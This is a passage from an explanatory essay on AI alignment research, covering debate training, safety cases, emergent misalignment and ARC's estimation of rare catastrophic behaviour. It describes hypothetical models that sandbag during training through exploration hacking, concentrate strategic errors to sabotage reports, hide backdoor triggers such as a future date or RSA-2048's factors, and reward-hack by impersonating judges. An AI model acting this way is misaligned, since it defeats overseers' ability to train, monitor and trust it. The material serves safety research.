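| Most discussion of AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Extra stories of misaligned AI | 51% | 40% |
| Extra stories of aligned AI | 9% | 6% |

Adding good examples helped much more than removing bad ones. The improvement extended to scenarios that the synthetic documents had not covered, and it persisted after post-training. With a prompt asking for helpful, honest and harmless behaviour, the ordinary model chose the misaligned action 34% of the time and the model trained with good examples did so 9% of the time. Adding the good examples only in the last 1% of base-model training worked nearly as well as adding them throughout (15.2% misaligned actions against 13.2%, after post-training and without that prompt). Scores on general tests of ability fell by two to four percentage points.

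This supports the permissive view to some extent, since developers found a bias, changed it with little effort and measured the result. But the test measures only the model's stated choices in hypothetical situations. A model that has learned how good AIs act in stories can pass without being disposed to act that way, much as a human simulator can pass without reporting what it knows. Unexpectedly, after post-training, the model trained on extra stories of misaligned AI chose the misaligned action less often than the ordinary model, although adding such stories late in training could cause a lasting increase in misaligned choices.

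Tice and colleagues used only one model size and couldn't afford to repeat the runs with different seeds. They cite work by Ji and colleagues suggesting that the influence of pretraining grows with model size and the amount of data, but they leave open how their own method scales. Nobody knows yet whether 1% of good examples would have the same effect on a model a hundred times larger, or whether the effect would last through much heavier reinforcement learning.

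### Emergent misalignment

In 2025, Betley and colleagues found an unfavourable bias in how language models generalise. They fine-tuned models to put security holes in code without telling the user. Some of the models then gave harmful or hostile answers to questions that had nothing to do with code. Researchers call this *emergent misalignment*. MacDiarmid and colleagues later found it in realistic post-training as well.

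The training data fit both a narrow rule, "write insecure code", and a broad one, "behave like somebody who wishes people harm". Training partly produced the broad rule, though a developer might have expected the narrow one because the data contained only insecure code. One of the best current defences is *inoculation prompting*, in which developers add an instruction during training that asks for the bad behaviour. The instruction provides another explanation for the insecure code, so training on that code has less effect on how the model behaves without the instruction.

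Betley and colleagues found emergent misalignment in a range of models, but much more strongly in some than in others. The models differed in far more than size, so the comparison doesn't show how the effect changes with scale. Tice and colleagues found that their good examples did not prevent emergent misalignment in their 6.9-billion-parameter models. A developer who relied on alignment pretraining could therefore still have lost its good results to a narrow set of bad data.

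### Relying only on measured quantities

On a middle view, developers may rely on a fact about learning if they state it exactly and can measure it. Christiano partly accepts this. He expects most alignment methods to depend on some numbers that researchers must find by experiment, especially to show that the methods are competitive. For example, researchers might prove that alignment multiplies the cost of training by a fixed factor, but they would need experiments to learn whether that factor is 1.01 or 101. He would be delighted with a method that depended on clearly defined quantities that follow scaling laws, which are formulas for how a quantity changes with model size.

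Some assumptions of this kind are much safer than others. Christiano's example is showing that models can predict some human preferences easily enough. If today's models can do this, bigger ones probably can too, since they can usually do what smaller ones could. An assumption about which of two behaviours training will favour is riskier. The resources the translator needs could rise smoothly with model size, and training would still switch to the human simulator once they passed 100 units.

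The programmers' company could predict that switch if its measurements were good enough. From values of 10 and 40 units at the first two sizes, it could estimate the power of 0.6 and expect the switch at about 46 times the original size. But many curves fit two measurements, so the company would have to train more models, perhaps at 20 and 30 times the original size, to check the formula before relying on it. It would also need some way to tell which reporter is the translator. If the staff can only do that by asking questions they already know the answers to, they can't distinguish an honest reporter from one that predicts what the staff believe.

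## Proofs that training succeeds when given enough resources

The programmers' company might train its models in a game that dishonest players lose, instead of trying to tell honest models from dishonest ones after training. The company would then have to prove that honest play earns the most reward, and check that training has found the play that earns the most.

The alignment team at the UK's AI Security Institute, a government research body, looks for what it calls *asymptotic guarantees*, which are proofs that a training process will meet a specification if it gets enough resources, such as training time, network capacity and good human data. Researchers then need separate evidence that real training comes close to the limit in the proof. The team chose this approach because experiments on current models may be too weak, while full formal verification may be too hard.

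A proof about the limit doesn't by itself bound the error of any finite model. Suppose a theorem guarantees only that the error rate eventually falls below any positive number. A process whose error rate after n training steps is 100/√n for large n would meet this guarantee, and would reach 1% after 100 million steps. So would a process that gives wrong answers half the time for the first 10⁴⁰ steps and none afterwards. A company using the method needs to know how fast the error falls. It also needs the required resources to grow slowly as its models become more capable, or the method won't be competitive.

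### Two AIs and a judge

The alignment team's main example is *debate*, which Geoffrey Irving, Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed in 2018. Two AIs argue about an answer, a person or a weaker AI decides who won, and training adjusts both debaters to win more often.

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) describes an AI that writes a large change to a program. A second AI claims that one function returns the wrong value on a certain input. The first AI traces through the function to defend it, and the second disputes a step that calls a software library. The first cites the library's documentation, and the second replies that the company runs a different version. The judge can settle the debate by looking up the version, without understanding the rest of the code.

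The honest debater is meant to win because a false answer needs a false claim somewhere to support it, and the opponent can trace that claim down through the smaller claims it depends on until the judge can check one. If each claim depends on ten smaller ones and the argument has six levels, there are a million claims at the bottom. The judge checks only one, but good debaters should steer towards the one that matters. In theory, if the debaters have unlimited computing power and play perfectly, a judge with modest resources can decide questions far too hard to solve alone.

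### Flaws that neither debater can find

Real debaters have limited computing power, which gives a dishonest debater a way to win. Let x be the product of two enormous prime numbers. A quick test shows that x isn't prime, but nobody knows an efficient way to find its factors. The dishonest debater claims that x is prime, divides the numbers between 1 and x into intervals, and claims for each interval that it contains no factor. The honest debater knows that at least one of the claims about the intervals is false but can't tell which. It has to guess, and will probably challenge a true claim and lose.

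This is the *obfuscated arguments problem*, which Beth Barnes described in 2020 after it came up in experiments. Because of it, UK AISI doesn't expect the older forms of debate to converge to honesty, even approximately.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues' solution is *prover–estimator debate*. One AI, the prover, breaks its argument into subclaims. The other, the estimator, only has to say how likely each subclaim is to be true. The prover then picks a subclaim and says whether the estimator's probability p is too high or too low. If the judge rules on that subclaim, the prover's reward is

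s × (truth − p),

where truth is 1 or 0, and s is 1 for "too low" and −1 for "too high". The estimator gets the opposite reward. Suppose p is 0.9 and the prover says "too high". It gains 0.9 if the subclaim is false and loses 0.1 if it is true. If such subclaims are true 90% of the time, the prover breaks even on average, so it profits only by knowing something that the estimator's probability leaves out. In the earlier rounds, the estimator's probabilities for the next set of subclaims take the place of the judge's ruling, which makes it costly for the estimator to contradict itself.

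The estimator can now handle the argument about x without finding a factor. For simplicity, suppose exactly one of 1,000 intervals contains a factor. The estimator gives each interval a 0.1% chance of containing it and rejects the conclusion that x is prime. The prover hasn't found the factor either, so it can gain very little by disputing these probabilities.

### What the theorem guarantees

Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove two things about this game. On nearly all questions, a prover that can answer every subclaim correctly, and has a stable argument, can earn at least 1/ρᵈ⁺¹ on average. Here d is the number of levels in the argument and ρ measures how fragile the argument is. Also, for any prover there is an estimator that limits its average reward to

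P(correct)/ρᵈ⁺¹ + η,

where P(correct) is the share of questions the prover answers correctly, and η is a margin that shrinks as the estimator uses more computation. If η is tiny, a prover that is right 60% of the time can earn only about 60% of what an honest one can count on. Developers could therefore infer the prover's accuracy from its reward, as long as the estimator has learned to play well enough.

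An argument has stability ρ if, whenever each subclaim is wrong with probability at most ε, the conclusion is wrong with probability at most ρε. Suppose two thirds of all studies find that a drug works. At least a quarter of those positive studies would have to be wrong to remove the majority, so the argument "most studies support the drug" has ρ = 4. In a proof with 100 steps that must all be correct, ρ is 100, because a 1% chance of error at each step can add up to a 100% chance of error somewhere.

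If the prover's only honest arguments are fragile, it loses the debate even when it is right. The developer then misses a true answer but doesn't accept a false one, so instability makes the method less useful but not less safe. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest that developers could send mathematical claims to a computer proof checker and keep debate for questions that depend on many pieces of uncertain evidence.

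The estimator's computation may still be unaffordable. Its size grows in proportion to

q × 2³q × n × d²/η²,

where 2³q means 2 to the power 3q, q is the number of subclaims at each step and n is the length of the question. With five subclaims, five levels, ρ = 2, and η at 1% of the honest prover's minimum reward, this comes to about 1.7 × 10¹⁴ times n. Each unit of that computation may involve a call to an AI like the prover. The formula is an upper limit that omits a constant factor, and a trained estimator might need far less, but the theorem doesn't guarantee that it will.

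The theorem also doesn't show how to train the estimator. The proof constructs one by gradient descent using the correct answers, which developers don't have. An earlier version of the proof contained an error in its definition of stability. Three researchers, now coauthors of the paper, found and corrected the error, and the corrected version dates from July 2026.

### Four claims about an AI researcher

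A *safety case* is a structured argument that a system is safe in a particular use. Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025), in *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, outline one for a slightly superhuman AI that does research for an AI company. The AI works in an offline data centre for perhaps 12 hours, doing what would take people one or two weeks. It sends out a report, and the staff reset the data centre. The safety case needs four claims, which have different kinds of support:

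| Claim | What a proof can show | What developers can measure | What they must assume for now |
|---|---|---|---|
| The AI has become good at the game | Efficient players that play well exist | Whether more training still raises reward | Training has not missed much better strategies |
| Good play means mostly honest answers | The game approximates an exhaustive debate | How often judges are right | An exhaustive debate reaches the truth, and small errors don't overturn it |
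| Honesty persists in use | Continued training limits losses if the reward is right | How often the AI is updated | Updates come soon enough to catch changes |
| The setting tolerates some errors | How many errors a given error rate allows | Little directly; experts study possible attacks | A few errors cannot cause a disaster |

Only part of this argument is a theorem, and Buhl and colleagues say that the overall case isn't strong with current techniques.

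In the exhaustive debate in the second claim, debaters would explore every argument and counterargument, and simulated human judges would rule on each path. Running it is infeasible. Even if it could be run, it might miss truths that people know only from experience, such as which research ideas are promising. A debater could also change the meaning of a word between subclaims, and a judge who saw only one subclaim wouldn't notice.

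Judges' mistakes matter most when they are systematic. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) asked people to choose between two statements about an unfamiliar scientific or technological development. By design, about half of the people began with a false belief about the topic. Reading a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 raised accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%, while advice from a single AI didn't help.

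If each judge were independently right 57.6% of the time, a majority of 101 judges would be right about 94% of the time. But if most people fall for the same bad argument on some questions, adding judges won't fix those answers, and training will reward the debater for using that argument. A long training run tends to cancel out random errors but not these shared ones.

Developers would also need AI judges to stand in for people, because training requires so many rulings. Carro and colleagues found mixed results for weaker AI judges. In a test without artificially assigned prior beliefs, GPT-5.2's accuracy rose from 84.9% to 90.4% with debate, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, though that drop might have been due to chance.

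### Models that hold back during training

The first claim in the safety case can fail even if the rewards are perfect, because rewards reinforce only what a model tries. If a model tries a winning strategy once in a billion attempts on average, the chance that it appears in a million attempts is only about 0.1%. The reward may then level off just as it would if no better strategy existed.

A model could cause this deliberately, which researchers call *exploration hacking*. For example, an estimator might detect signs of an obfuscated argument but never lower its probabilities in response, so that training can't make it better at exposing such arguments. The prover would keep winning with false answers. The theorem would still be true, because it guarantees only that a better estimator exists, but the company would no longer have reason to trust the prover. In *Exploration Hacking*, Jang,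 Falck and colleagues (2026) built models that could resist reinforcement learning by underperforming, and found that monitors could detect simple forms of this behaviour.

Buhl and colleagues therefore require *exploration guarantees*, meaning evidence that a model isn't passing up much higher rewards. One idea is to sample many answers from a trusted model and measure how much the best one improves as the number of answers grows, which gives a rough minimum for what further training should achieve. Another is to keep one debater fixed and train its opponent harder. If the fixed debater's reward barely falls, that is some evidence against exploration hacking, though the opponent might keep holding back.

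Nobody yet has a robust exploration guarantee. Buhl and colleagues are still optimistic, partly because researchers can measure missed reward without defining or detecting "scheming". This advantage depends on the reward being right, because with a bad reward, better exploration may only help a model find new ways to exploit the judge.

### How much damage an average error rate allows

The third and fourth claims depend on a *low-stakes setting*, in which a few decisions can do only a little damage. If one decision does at most D damage and the developer retrains the AI every k decisions, the AI can do at most Dk damage before the next retraining.

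Over T decisions, Buhl and colleagues put the total loss, compared with using an aligned system, at roughly

Dk√T + DεT,

where ε is the error rate that remains after debate training. The first part comes from the delay in adapting to new situations, and its average per decision shrinks towards zero. The second part doesn't shrink. If D is $1,000 and ε is 0.1%, the company keeps losing about $1 per decision, which it may be happy to pay. If a single decision could destroy the company, the same formula offers no comfort.

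Even in the research example, an average error rate can be misleading. Suppose the AI takes 2,000 actions during each stay in the data centre and needs 20 errors to sabotage a report. With an average error rate of 0.1%, it makes two errors per stay on average. If the errors are independent, the chance of 20 or more in one stay is below one in a trillion. But if the AI chooses when to make them, it could behave perfectly in 90% of its stays and make 20 errors in each of the others. The average would still be two, and one report in ten would be sabotaged.

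UK AISI acknowledges that learning theory usually treats the remaining failures as random, while a sufficiently advanced AI might choose them strategically. Resetting the data centre makes it harder for the AI to spread a plan over several stays, but doesn't stop it from concentrating its errors in a single stay. Copies of the same model might also follow the same plan without communicating. The company would need a limit on errors in every stay, or some way to bound rare failures directly.

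### Debate training in 2026

In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026), Kenton, Janzer and colleagues at Google DeepMind trained a model to solve competition-style maths problems and criticise solutions, with a weaker model as the judge. They used the correct answers only to measure the results.

Without a critic, the model soon learned to exploit the judge, and its reward kept rising while its accuracy fell. By 30% of the way through training, about 90% of its solutions included text that impersonated the judge or a critic. With a critic, the judge stayed reliable for much longer and accuracy didn't collapse. Accuracy peaked at 74.7%, compared with 72.6% without a critic and 77.3% with rewards based on the correct answers, so debate closed about 45% of the gap between those two.

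This is good evidence that an opponent can protect a weak judge during real training, at least in maths, but weaker evidence that training finds an honest equilibrium. When the critic could write as much as it liked, it won almost every debate by exploiting the judge's preference for long answers, so Kenton and colleagues limited it to 150 words. With an even weaker judge, the critic often invented quotations and errors. The solutions improved even though the critic was not honest, but the safety case needs both players to be honest.

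Kenton and colleagues didn't use the prover–estimator game, but Guan and Hou (2026), in *When Debate Fails*, tried to train small models (1 to 8 billion parameters) to play it on reading-comprehension questions. The estimator's probabilities didn't become reliably more accurate, and the prover hardly changed its behaviour. Some of the prover's subclaims had little to do with the claim they were supposed to support. Guan and Hou blame a mismatch between the game's incentives and what gradient descent learns, but say that they haven't refuted the theory. Their models were too weak to play the game properly, so larger models could do much better. They also didn't test obfuscated arguments.

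Developers can at least test whether a critic is likely to help their judge. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, studied debates on coding and logic problems without training the debaters. The critic helped in three of five pairings of a strong model with a weaker judge. In those three, the critic was better than the judge at recognising wrong answers, and the judge checked the critic's objections instead of repeating them. Five pairings are too few for a general rule, but developers could repeat the check for each new model.

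Researchers still have no asymptotic guarantee for neural networks. Resolution, a non-profit that Irving and others launched in 2026, plans to prove theorems under assumptions about training and bring actual training closer to those assumptions, rather than prove such a guarantee. Until that work succeeds, the proofs mainly help developers decide which training games are worth trying.

### An imitator that asks when it is unsure

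*Fully General Online Imitation Learning*, a 2021 paper by Michael Cohen, Marcus Hutter and Neel Nanda, proves a theorem that deals with rare events more directly. Their AI imitates a person by keeping many models of how the person might act. At each step, it gives each action the lowest probability that any still-plausible model assigns to it. With the remaining probability, it asks the person what to do.

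Suppose three plausible models give action A probabilities of 90%, 80% and 50%, and give action B the rest. The AI uses the lowest probability for each action, so it takes A 50% of the time, takes B 10% of the time, and asks the person the remaining 40%. If even one plausible model gives an action zero probability, the AI never takes that action without asking. As long as the true model of the person stays on the list, the AI is never more likely than the person to choose a harmful action on its own. Cohen, Hutter and Nanda prove that events that would be unlikely with the person in charge stay unlikely with the AI in charge, and that the AI asks less and less often.

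This covers disasters that an average error rate could hide. However, it assumes that one of the AI's models is correct and doesn't account for how much computation so many models require. An imitator is also not much use for tasks the person can't do, the same problem the imitation driver had.

In comments on the result, Christiano was mainly concerned about how many questions the imitator would have to ask. Suppose there are N equally likely models of a person, only one of them correct, and N decisions that could each be catastrophic. On each decision, a different model outputs the catastrophic action while all the others output the right one. Nothing distinguishes the bad model in advance, so a safe imitator has to ask the person about essentially every decision. That takes about N questions, or 1 divided by the initial probability of the correct model.

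Christiano thought this probability was likely below 10⁻²⁰. At one question per second, 10²⁰ questions would take about 3 trillion years. Learning theorists usually hope for the number of questions to grow with the logarithm of 1 divided by the probability, which in base 2 would be only about 66. Learning first from existing records of human behaviour could give the imitator a better starting guess, but Christiano expected the probability of the exact truth to stay very low. He thought a practical guarantee would have to use the fact that most wrong models make unintentional mistakes and few wait for a chance to cause a catastrophe.

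## Estimating rare catastrophic behaviour from a model's internals

A model that waits for a chance to cause a catastrophe may behave well on almost every input. Suppose a company's large model misbehaves on one request in a trillion. If staff test it on a million requests, they have about a one in a million chance of seeing a failure. Once customers send it a billion requests a day, it will fail about once every three years.

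The failure rate can also jump. In *Low probability estimation*, a talk about work at ARC, Hilton (2025) describes a model that behaves well until it decides that the year is 2032, and then fails on every request. Developers could show it news articles with altered dates, but a capable model might spot the inconsistencies and conclude that it was being tested.

ARC is currently trying to estimate the probability of such a failure from the model's weights, and then to train the model so that the estimate falls.

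### The planned procedure

Mike Winer, a researcher at ARC, sets out the plan in Alignment Research Center's *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* (2026), though he speaks only for himself. It has four steps:

1. A monitor follows training and detects structure as it forms in the weights.
2. The monitor converts this structure into "advice", a formal description that another algorithm can use.
3. An estimator takes the advice, the weights and a description of the likely inputs, and estimates the probability of a catastrophe.
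4. Further training adjusts the model to lower the estimate.

Alignment Research Center's *Competing with sampling* (2025) gives a simple example of structure that makes a rare event's probability easier to estimate. Suppose a program that detects catastrophes raises the alarm only when three conditions all hold. If each holds for one input in a million and the three are independent, the chance of an alarm is 10⁻¹⁸. Measuring the conditions separately takes about 3 million samples, while waiting for an alarm would take about 10¹⁸. But if the conditions always occurred together, the probability would be one in a million, so the estimator has to account for how they are related.

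Real networks will contain far more complicated structure. ARC expects that the advice could be as long as the network and just as incomprehensible to people. That is acceptable in this plan because only the estimator has to use it.

If the plan works, developers won't need to know which models the training process tends to favour. A dangerous tendency would raise the estimate whatever its cause, and further training would then reduce it.

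### The matching sampling principle

ARC's *matching sampling principle* is the conjecture that whatever developers can estimate by sampling, a "mechanistic" estimator can estimate at least as well with the same computing power. In the version that ARC endorses, the estimator receives the weights, the advice and a randomly chosen question c about the network. It may take about as long as 1/ε² runs of the network, and it must satisfy

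average of (estimate − true value)² ≤ ε² × average variance of the output,

where both averages are over the random questions. Sampling 1/ε² inputs achieves the same accuracy. The questions are random because the advice could otherwise just state the answer to the one question that mattered.

ARC has no formal definition of "mechanistic". Winer's working rule is that an estimate may never rest on the assumption that unchecked behaviour resembles checked behaviour. He illustrates this with the whole numbers from 1 to 2³⁰, about a billion. Let λ(i) be +1 if i has an even number of prime factors, such as 10 = 2 × 5, and −1 if it has an odd number, such as 12 = 2 × 2 × 3. The task is to estimate S, the average of λ over the range.

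Suppose we check 100 of these numbers and find that 60 are even cases and 40 are odd, so the values of λ add up to 20. A sampling estimate assumes that the other billion numbers are like these, so it divides by 100 and gives S = 0.2. A mechanistic estimate assumes that λ is equally likely to be +1 or −1 at each number, independently of its values at the others. The checks then determine only 100 terms of the sum, and the remaining terms still have an expected value of zero, so the estimate is 20/2³⁰, or about 0.00000002.

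If λ behaves like a series of coin flips, the magnitude of the true S should be around 1/√(2³⁰), or 0.00003. The mechanistic estimate is off by about that much, while an estimate from 100 samples is typically off by 0.1. To match the mechanistic estimate, sampling would need about as many numbers as the whole range contains.

The mechanistic estimate could be very inaccurate if its assumptions were false. Mathematicians have proved that λ averages to zero in the long run. Winer describes the independence assumption as unproven but says it would follow from the Riemann hypothesis, which implies that the sum of λ's values stays about as small as it would if each value were set by a coin flip.

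ARC believes that whenever a mechanistic estimate is wrong by more than chance can explain, there is a structural reason that could be given to the estimator as advice. *Competing with sampling* gives the example of a circuit with 100 input bits that outputs 1 for 49% of inputs, although a simple argument gives 50%. The reason might be that only the first 10 bits affect the output. Given this advice, the estimator can check all 1,024 combinations of those bits and get the exact answer.

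This rule is much stricter than ordinary testing. If the company's large model behaved well on a million requests, that would be evidence only about those requests, so the model couldn't lower the estimate much by behaving well whenever somebody was checking.

### Networks with random weights

The principle has worked best on untrained networks. Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*, study multilayer perceptrons, simple networks in which each layer multiplies its input by a table of weights and applies a fixed function to each result. Their algorithm estimates the average output of a particular network with random weights without running any inputs through it. It starts from a statistical summary of all the inputs (means, correlations and higher-order measures called cumulants) and calculates how each layer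 changes that summary.

For a network of width n (n units per layer), the algorithm reaches a mean squared error of order ε² in time proportional to n/ε², while sampling takes time proportional to n²/ε². The proof covers networks with a fixed number of layers and polynomial functions between them, and it requires a fairly small ε. In experiments on networks of width 256, the algorithm did about 1,000 times better than sampling when there were two hidden layers and 10 to 100 times better when there were four. With eight, its most detailed version did worse than sampling. Wu and colleagues conjecture that the error depends on the ratio of depth to width, in which case the algorithm could handle more layers in wider networks.

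They also tested rare events, using about as much computation as drawing 5,695 samples. If an event has a probability of one in 100,000, that many samples will usually miss it and give an estimate of zero, and a single hit gives an estimate about 18 times too high. The algorithm had an error under 30% for probabilities around two in a million, and beat every other method they tried for probabilities down to roughly two in 100 million.

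This is a success for the principle, but random networks contain almost none of the structure that makes trained ones hard to analyse. When Wu and colleagues used the estimates to train a small network to copy another, the method was slightly less efficient than ordinary training, possibly because the guarantees on the estimates stop applying once training has changed the weights. They think estimates for trained networks will probably require a record of the training.

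### Small language models

In *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, Wu and Hilton (2024) tested estimation methods on trained one-, two- and four-layer transformers, the kind of network behind modern language models. As a stand-in for a catastrophe, they used a particular token becoming the model's top prediction for a piece of random text. They chose tokens for which this probability was between one in 100,000 and one in a billion, as measured by running the model about 4.3 billion times. Each estimation method was limited to about 65,000 runs.

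Two of the methods search for text that produces the token, then correct for how unusual that text is. ARC's own method, *quadratic logit decomposition* (QLD), records the model's internal state just before the output. It splits each state into two parts and combines every first part with every second part, so 65,000 real states yield about 4.3 billion artificial ones. The estimate is good if the two parts are independent and affect the output about equally.

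Wu and Hilton scored each estimate q against the true probability p by p/q − ln(p/q) − 1. An exact estimate scores 0, one that is ten times too high scores 1.4, and one that is ten times too low scores 6.7. These are the averages over eight kinds of text:

| Method | 1 layer | 2 layers | 4 layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| One fixed guess for all tokens | 2.49 | 2.59 | 2.62 |
| QLD | 1.70 | 2.09 | 2.16 |
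| Search that treats each input token separately | 1.37 | 1.70 | 1.92 |
| Search that allows for interactions between tokens | 1.55 | 1.65 | 1.48 |

QLD did better than guessing but worse than both kinds of search, and its advantage over guessing shrank as the models got deeper. Using many more samples helped only up to a point, so a large part of its error must have come from its independence assumption.

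The comparison may have unfairly favoured search, which often finds no examples and returns an estimate of zero. Wu and Hilton's score is infinite for an estimate of zero, so they first adjusted every method's estimates with a formula fitted to the true probabilities, which a developer wouldn't have. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (Parulekar and Liu, 2026) used a score that allows zeros and tested a new method that explores internal states in stages. For example, if one state in ten passes at each of nine stages, the estimate is one in a billion.

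When overestimates and underestimates were penalized about equally, the new method came first on the one-layer and four-layer models and tied with QLD on the two-layer model. QLD did better when underestimates were penalized much more heavily, because it tends to overestimate, which is the safer error when estimating the risk of a catastrophe.

Methods that use internal states therefore look more competitive than they did in 2024. But both of these methods start from samples and use only the last internal state. Hilton says ARC hopes for methods that make much more use of the earlier layers.

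ARC isn't satisfied with search because it has to find an input that causes the behaviour. Suppose a model outputs the SHA-256 hash of its input, a scrambled 256-bit code. Treating the output as random gives an estimated probability of 2⁻²⁵⁶ for any chosen code, even though finding an input that produces that code is infeasible. Using search to train the model also amounts to ordinary adversarial training, in which developers look for inputs that cause bad behaviour and add them to the training data.

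### Why the monitor has to follow training

Most cryptographers believe *indistinguishability obfuscation* is possible. It is a way to scramble any program so that, roughly, its code reveals nothing beyond the program's output for each input. A neural network is a program, so if somebody used this method to scramble a network that contains a hidden trigger, no feasible analysis of the finished weights would find the trigger.

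Ordinary training may never produce such a network, but ARC wants a method that works in the worst case. An observer who watched the scrambling would have seen the original program, and Winer hopes a monitor can record each piece of structure as it forms. Whenever the model learned a new fact, the advice would gain it too. A plan that relied on chemistry no human knows should therefore still raise the estimate. This would avoid the difficulty in ARC's earlier work on honest reporters, where people would have had to learn everything the model knew.

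A record of training can also contain facts that the weights don't explain. Suppose the training algorithm tries many random networks and keeps one that happens to fail unusually often. An analysis of that network's structure would underestimate its failure rate, because the rate is partly due to bad luck. A monitor of the training process would have a record of how the network was selected.

*Competing with sampling* therefore includes a "train and explain" version of the principle. This version is the conjecture that every training algorithm has a matching explaining algorithm, which has access to the same random seed and takes about as long to run. If the conjecture is true, the company would pay about twice as much to train its large model. Alignment would take about half the budget at every scale, so the method would miss Christiano's 2017 target of a share that falls towards zero. A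 developer might well accept that cost.

Nobody has built such a monitor for a realistic network. Winer says ARC doesn't fully understand even one non-trivial case of finding structure and using it as advice, and that continued failure on simple examples would be "a huge red flag".

### Gaps that ARC admits

The estimator needs a description of the inputs, but nobody can write a formula for the requests that users will send. Winer would learn about the inputs from samples and apply the strict rule only to the network. He argues that training has optimised the network to look good to people, and possibly to fool them, while nobody has optimised the world that way except attackers who tamper with data. In a simple case, the inputs follow a bell curve with an unknown mean. The developer estimates the mean from samples and calculates the network's average output for that curve. This is more accurate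 than running the same samples through the network, but ARC has spent very little time on realistic data.

ARC also needs a mathematical function that scores the model's outputs, so that there is something to align the model to. A team of AI systems could act as a catastrophe detector, but a smarter model might fool it. The estimator would then correctly report a low probability of an alarm, even if the probability of a catastrophe was high. Winer calls this the most neglected part of the agenda.

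The third gap is *mechanistic anomaly detection*, which would recognise when an output looks good for the wrong reason, such as a hacked camera. Winer can't say how it would work, and nobody has turned the idea into a precise conjecture. He lists it as optional, but without it or some substitute, the score could have the same weakness as human ratings of camera footage.

### Matolcsi's obstacles

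David Matolcsi worked at ARC for a little over a year and describes in *Obstacles in ARC's agenda* why he became sceptical. One obstacle is that an explanation has limited capacity, so the algorithm that builds it must select which parts of the network's behaviour to explain. Matolcsi considers this selection crucial and extremely hard, and says nobody knows how to do it. An explanation that covered only common behaviour could leave out the mechanism behind a rare catastrophe.

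*Low Probability Estimation* raises several more problems. One involves correlations between inputs' properties. Suppose a model behaves catastrophically when a request is extremely untrue, extremely unkind and extremely unnecessary, and each property appears in 2 of 10,000 samples. If the properties are independent, all three occur together in about 8 requests in a trillion. If they always occur together, the rate is 2 in 10,000, which is 25 million times higher. The correlation depends on users, so even a perfect analysis of the model may not reveal it.

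ARC answers that the estimator only has to know as much as the model does. Matolcsi spent a year trying to understand what this means and still couldn't explain it. If ARC means extracting the probability that a scheming model assigns to its trigger, he thinks ARC again faces its earlier problem of getting a model to report what it knows.

Developers could construct artificial distributions of inputs and train the model to be safe on all of them, so that they don't have to predict real requests. Matolcsi doubts that anyone can construct distributions that are realistic enough and also include the trigger. Hilton suggests randomising the details that developers can't get right. For the model waiting for 2032, they could vary the president's name and hope some of the resulting articles are convincing. Even then, the estimate has to be very reliable, because training might otherwise exploit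 its errors instead of making the model safer.

A scheming model could also choose a trigger that developers can't produce. Christiano's old example is the prime factorisation of RSA-2048, a 617-digit number that nobody has factorised. Any ordinary distribution would give the right factors an astronomically small probability, so training would have almost no effect on the plan. Hilton thinks developers might instead describe a distribution indirectly, for example as all inputs with a certain hash. They could describe requests that contain the factors of RSA-2048 in the same way, but they would have to think of that trigger first.

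Matolcsi's biggest worry is that the method may not work at all. As an example, he asks for the probability that ChatGPT, given ten random words, writes at least 100 words and ends with a particular threat. He thinks a reliable estimate is clearly impossible because this could happen in so many ways. He wrote before ARC published its results on random networks. Those results weaken his complaint about the lack of progress, but they don't show how to estimate the probability in his example, because ChatGPT is a trained model.

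### Christiano's reasons for returning

Christiano returned to lead ARC in 2026. In *Returning to ARC*, he estimates a 20–30% chance that existing alignment methods break down before broadly superhuman AI, meaning that developers could no longer use them to get competitive work out of an AI without it taking over. He worries that the methods would fail together. For instance, very capable models might learn to do whatever gets rewarded in training, however developers adjust the details. He argues that ARC's methods would probably still work in that case because they don't rely on finding settings that make a model generalise well.

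The plan depends on two assumptions. The first is that every pattern in a computation has a good explanation, which Christiano thinks is very likely. The second is that explaining a pattern isn't much harder than finding it, so if gradient descent can find a capable network, a similar search can find its explanation. He thinks this is less than 50% likely. His evidence for it is that mathematicians who found thousands of patterns by hand also explained them by hand. This is limited support for a claim about networks with trillions of parameters, and Christiano says in the comments that ARC can't yet fully explain even the simplest trained networks.

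Christiano gives ARC about a 10% chance of achieving its most ambitious goals before AI makes human researchers obsolete. He expects its work over the next few years to cut the risk of an AI takeover by about a fiftieth, for example from 20% to 19.6%. He also concedes that existing methods may well be good enough in principle and that developers could still fail by applying them badly, which is a reason to work on those methods instead of ARC's. One advantage of ARC's approach is that it is specific enough for researchers to see if it fails. If it is going to fail, Christiano sees a significant chance that ARC will find out within 6 to 12 months.

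## Arguments that alignment carries over from one capability level to the next

ARC's plan depends on tools that nobody has built yet. Developers might instead secure alignment one level at a time, using each model to help make the next. The argument for this has the form of a mathematical induction:

1. A weak model, at level 1, is aligned.
2. If the model at level n is aligned, developers can use it to produce an aligned model at level n + 1.
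3. Developers can therefore produce an aligned model at every level.

People can check a weak enough model themselves, so premise 1 is fairly easy to accept. Most of the dispute is about premise 2, which has to hold at capability levels nobody has reached. Premise 2 is appealing because it means nobody has to judge, without help, a model far more capable than they are. The programmers' company can't read everything its large model will write, but it might manage with help from a model nearly as good.

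### Iterated amplification

Christiano's ALBA was an early proposal of this kind. A person trains a weak agent by rewarding good behaviour. Several copies of the agent then work together, which should make them more capable than one copy, and this team decides the rewards for a slightly stronger agent. Copies of the stronger agent form the next team, and so on.

*Iterated amplification*, a later version, splits each step into two parts. In amplification, a person does a hard task with help from many copies of the current model. In distillation, developers train a new model to produce the same results quickly and without help.

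For example, suppose developers want a superhuman personal assistant. They train the first model, A₀, to imitate a human assistant. A person then asks one copy of A₀ to schedule a client's meetings, another to order lunch and another to balance the client's budget, and combines their work. This takes more time and compute than using one copy, but the decisions should be better. The developers train A₁ to reproduce those decisions, the person then works with copies of A₁, and the cycle repeats.

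Capability could grow quickly. If A₀ imitates one person, and the person always consults two copies of the latest model, then A₁ imitates a group of three people and A₂ imitates a group of seven. After nine rounds the model imitates 1,023 people, and after nineteen it imitates about a million.

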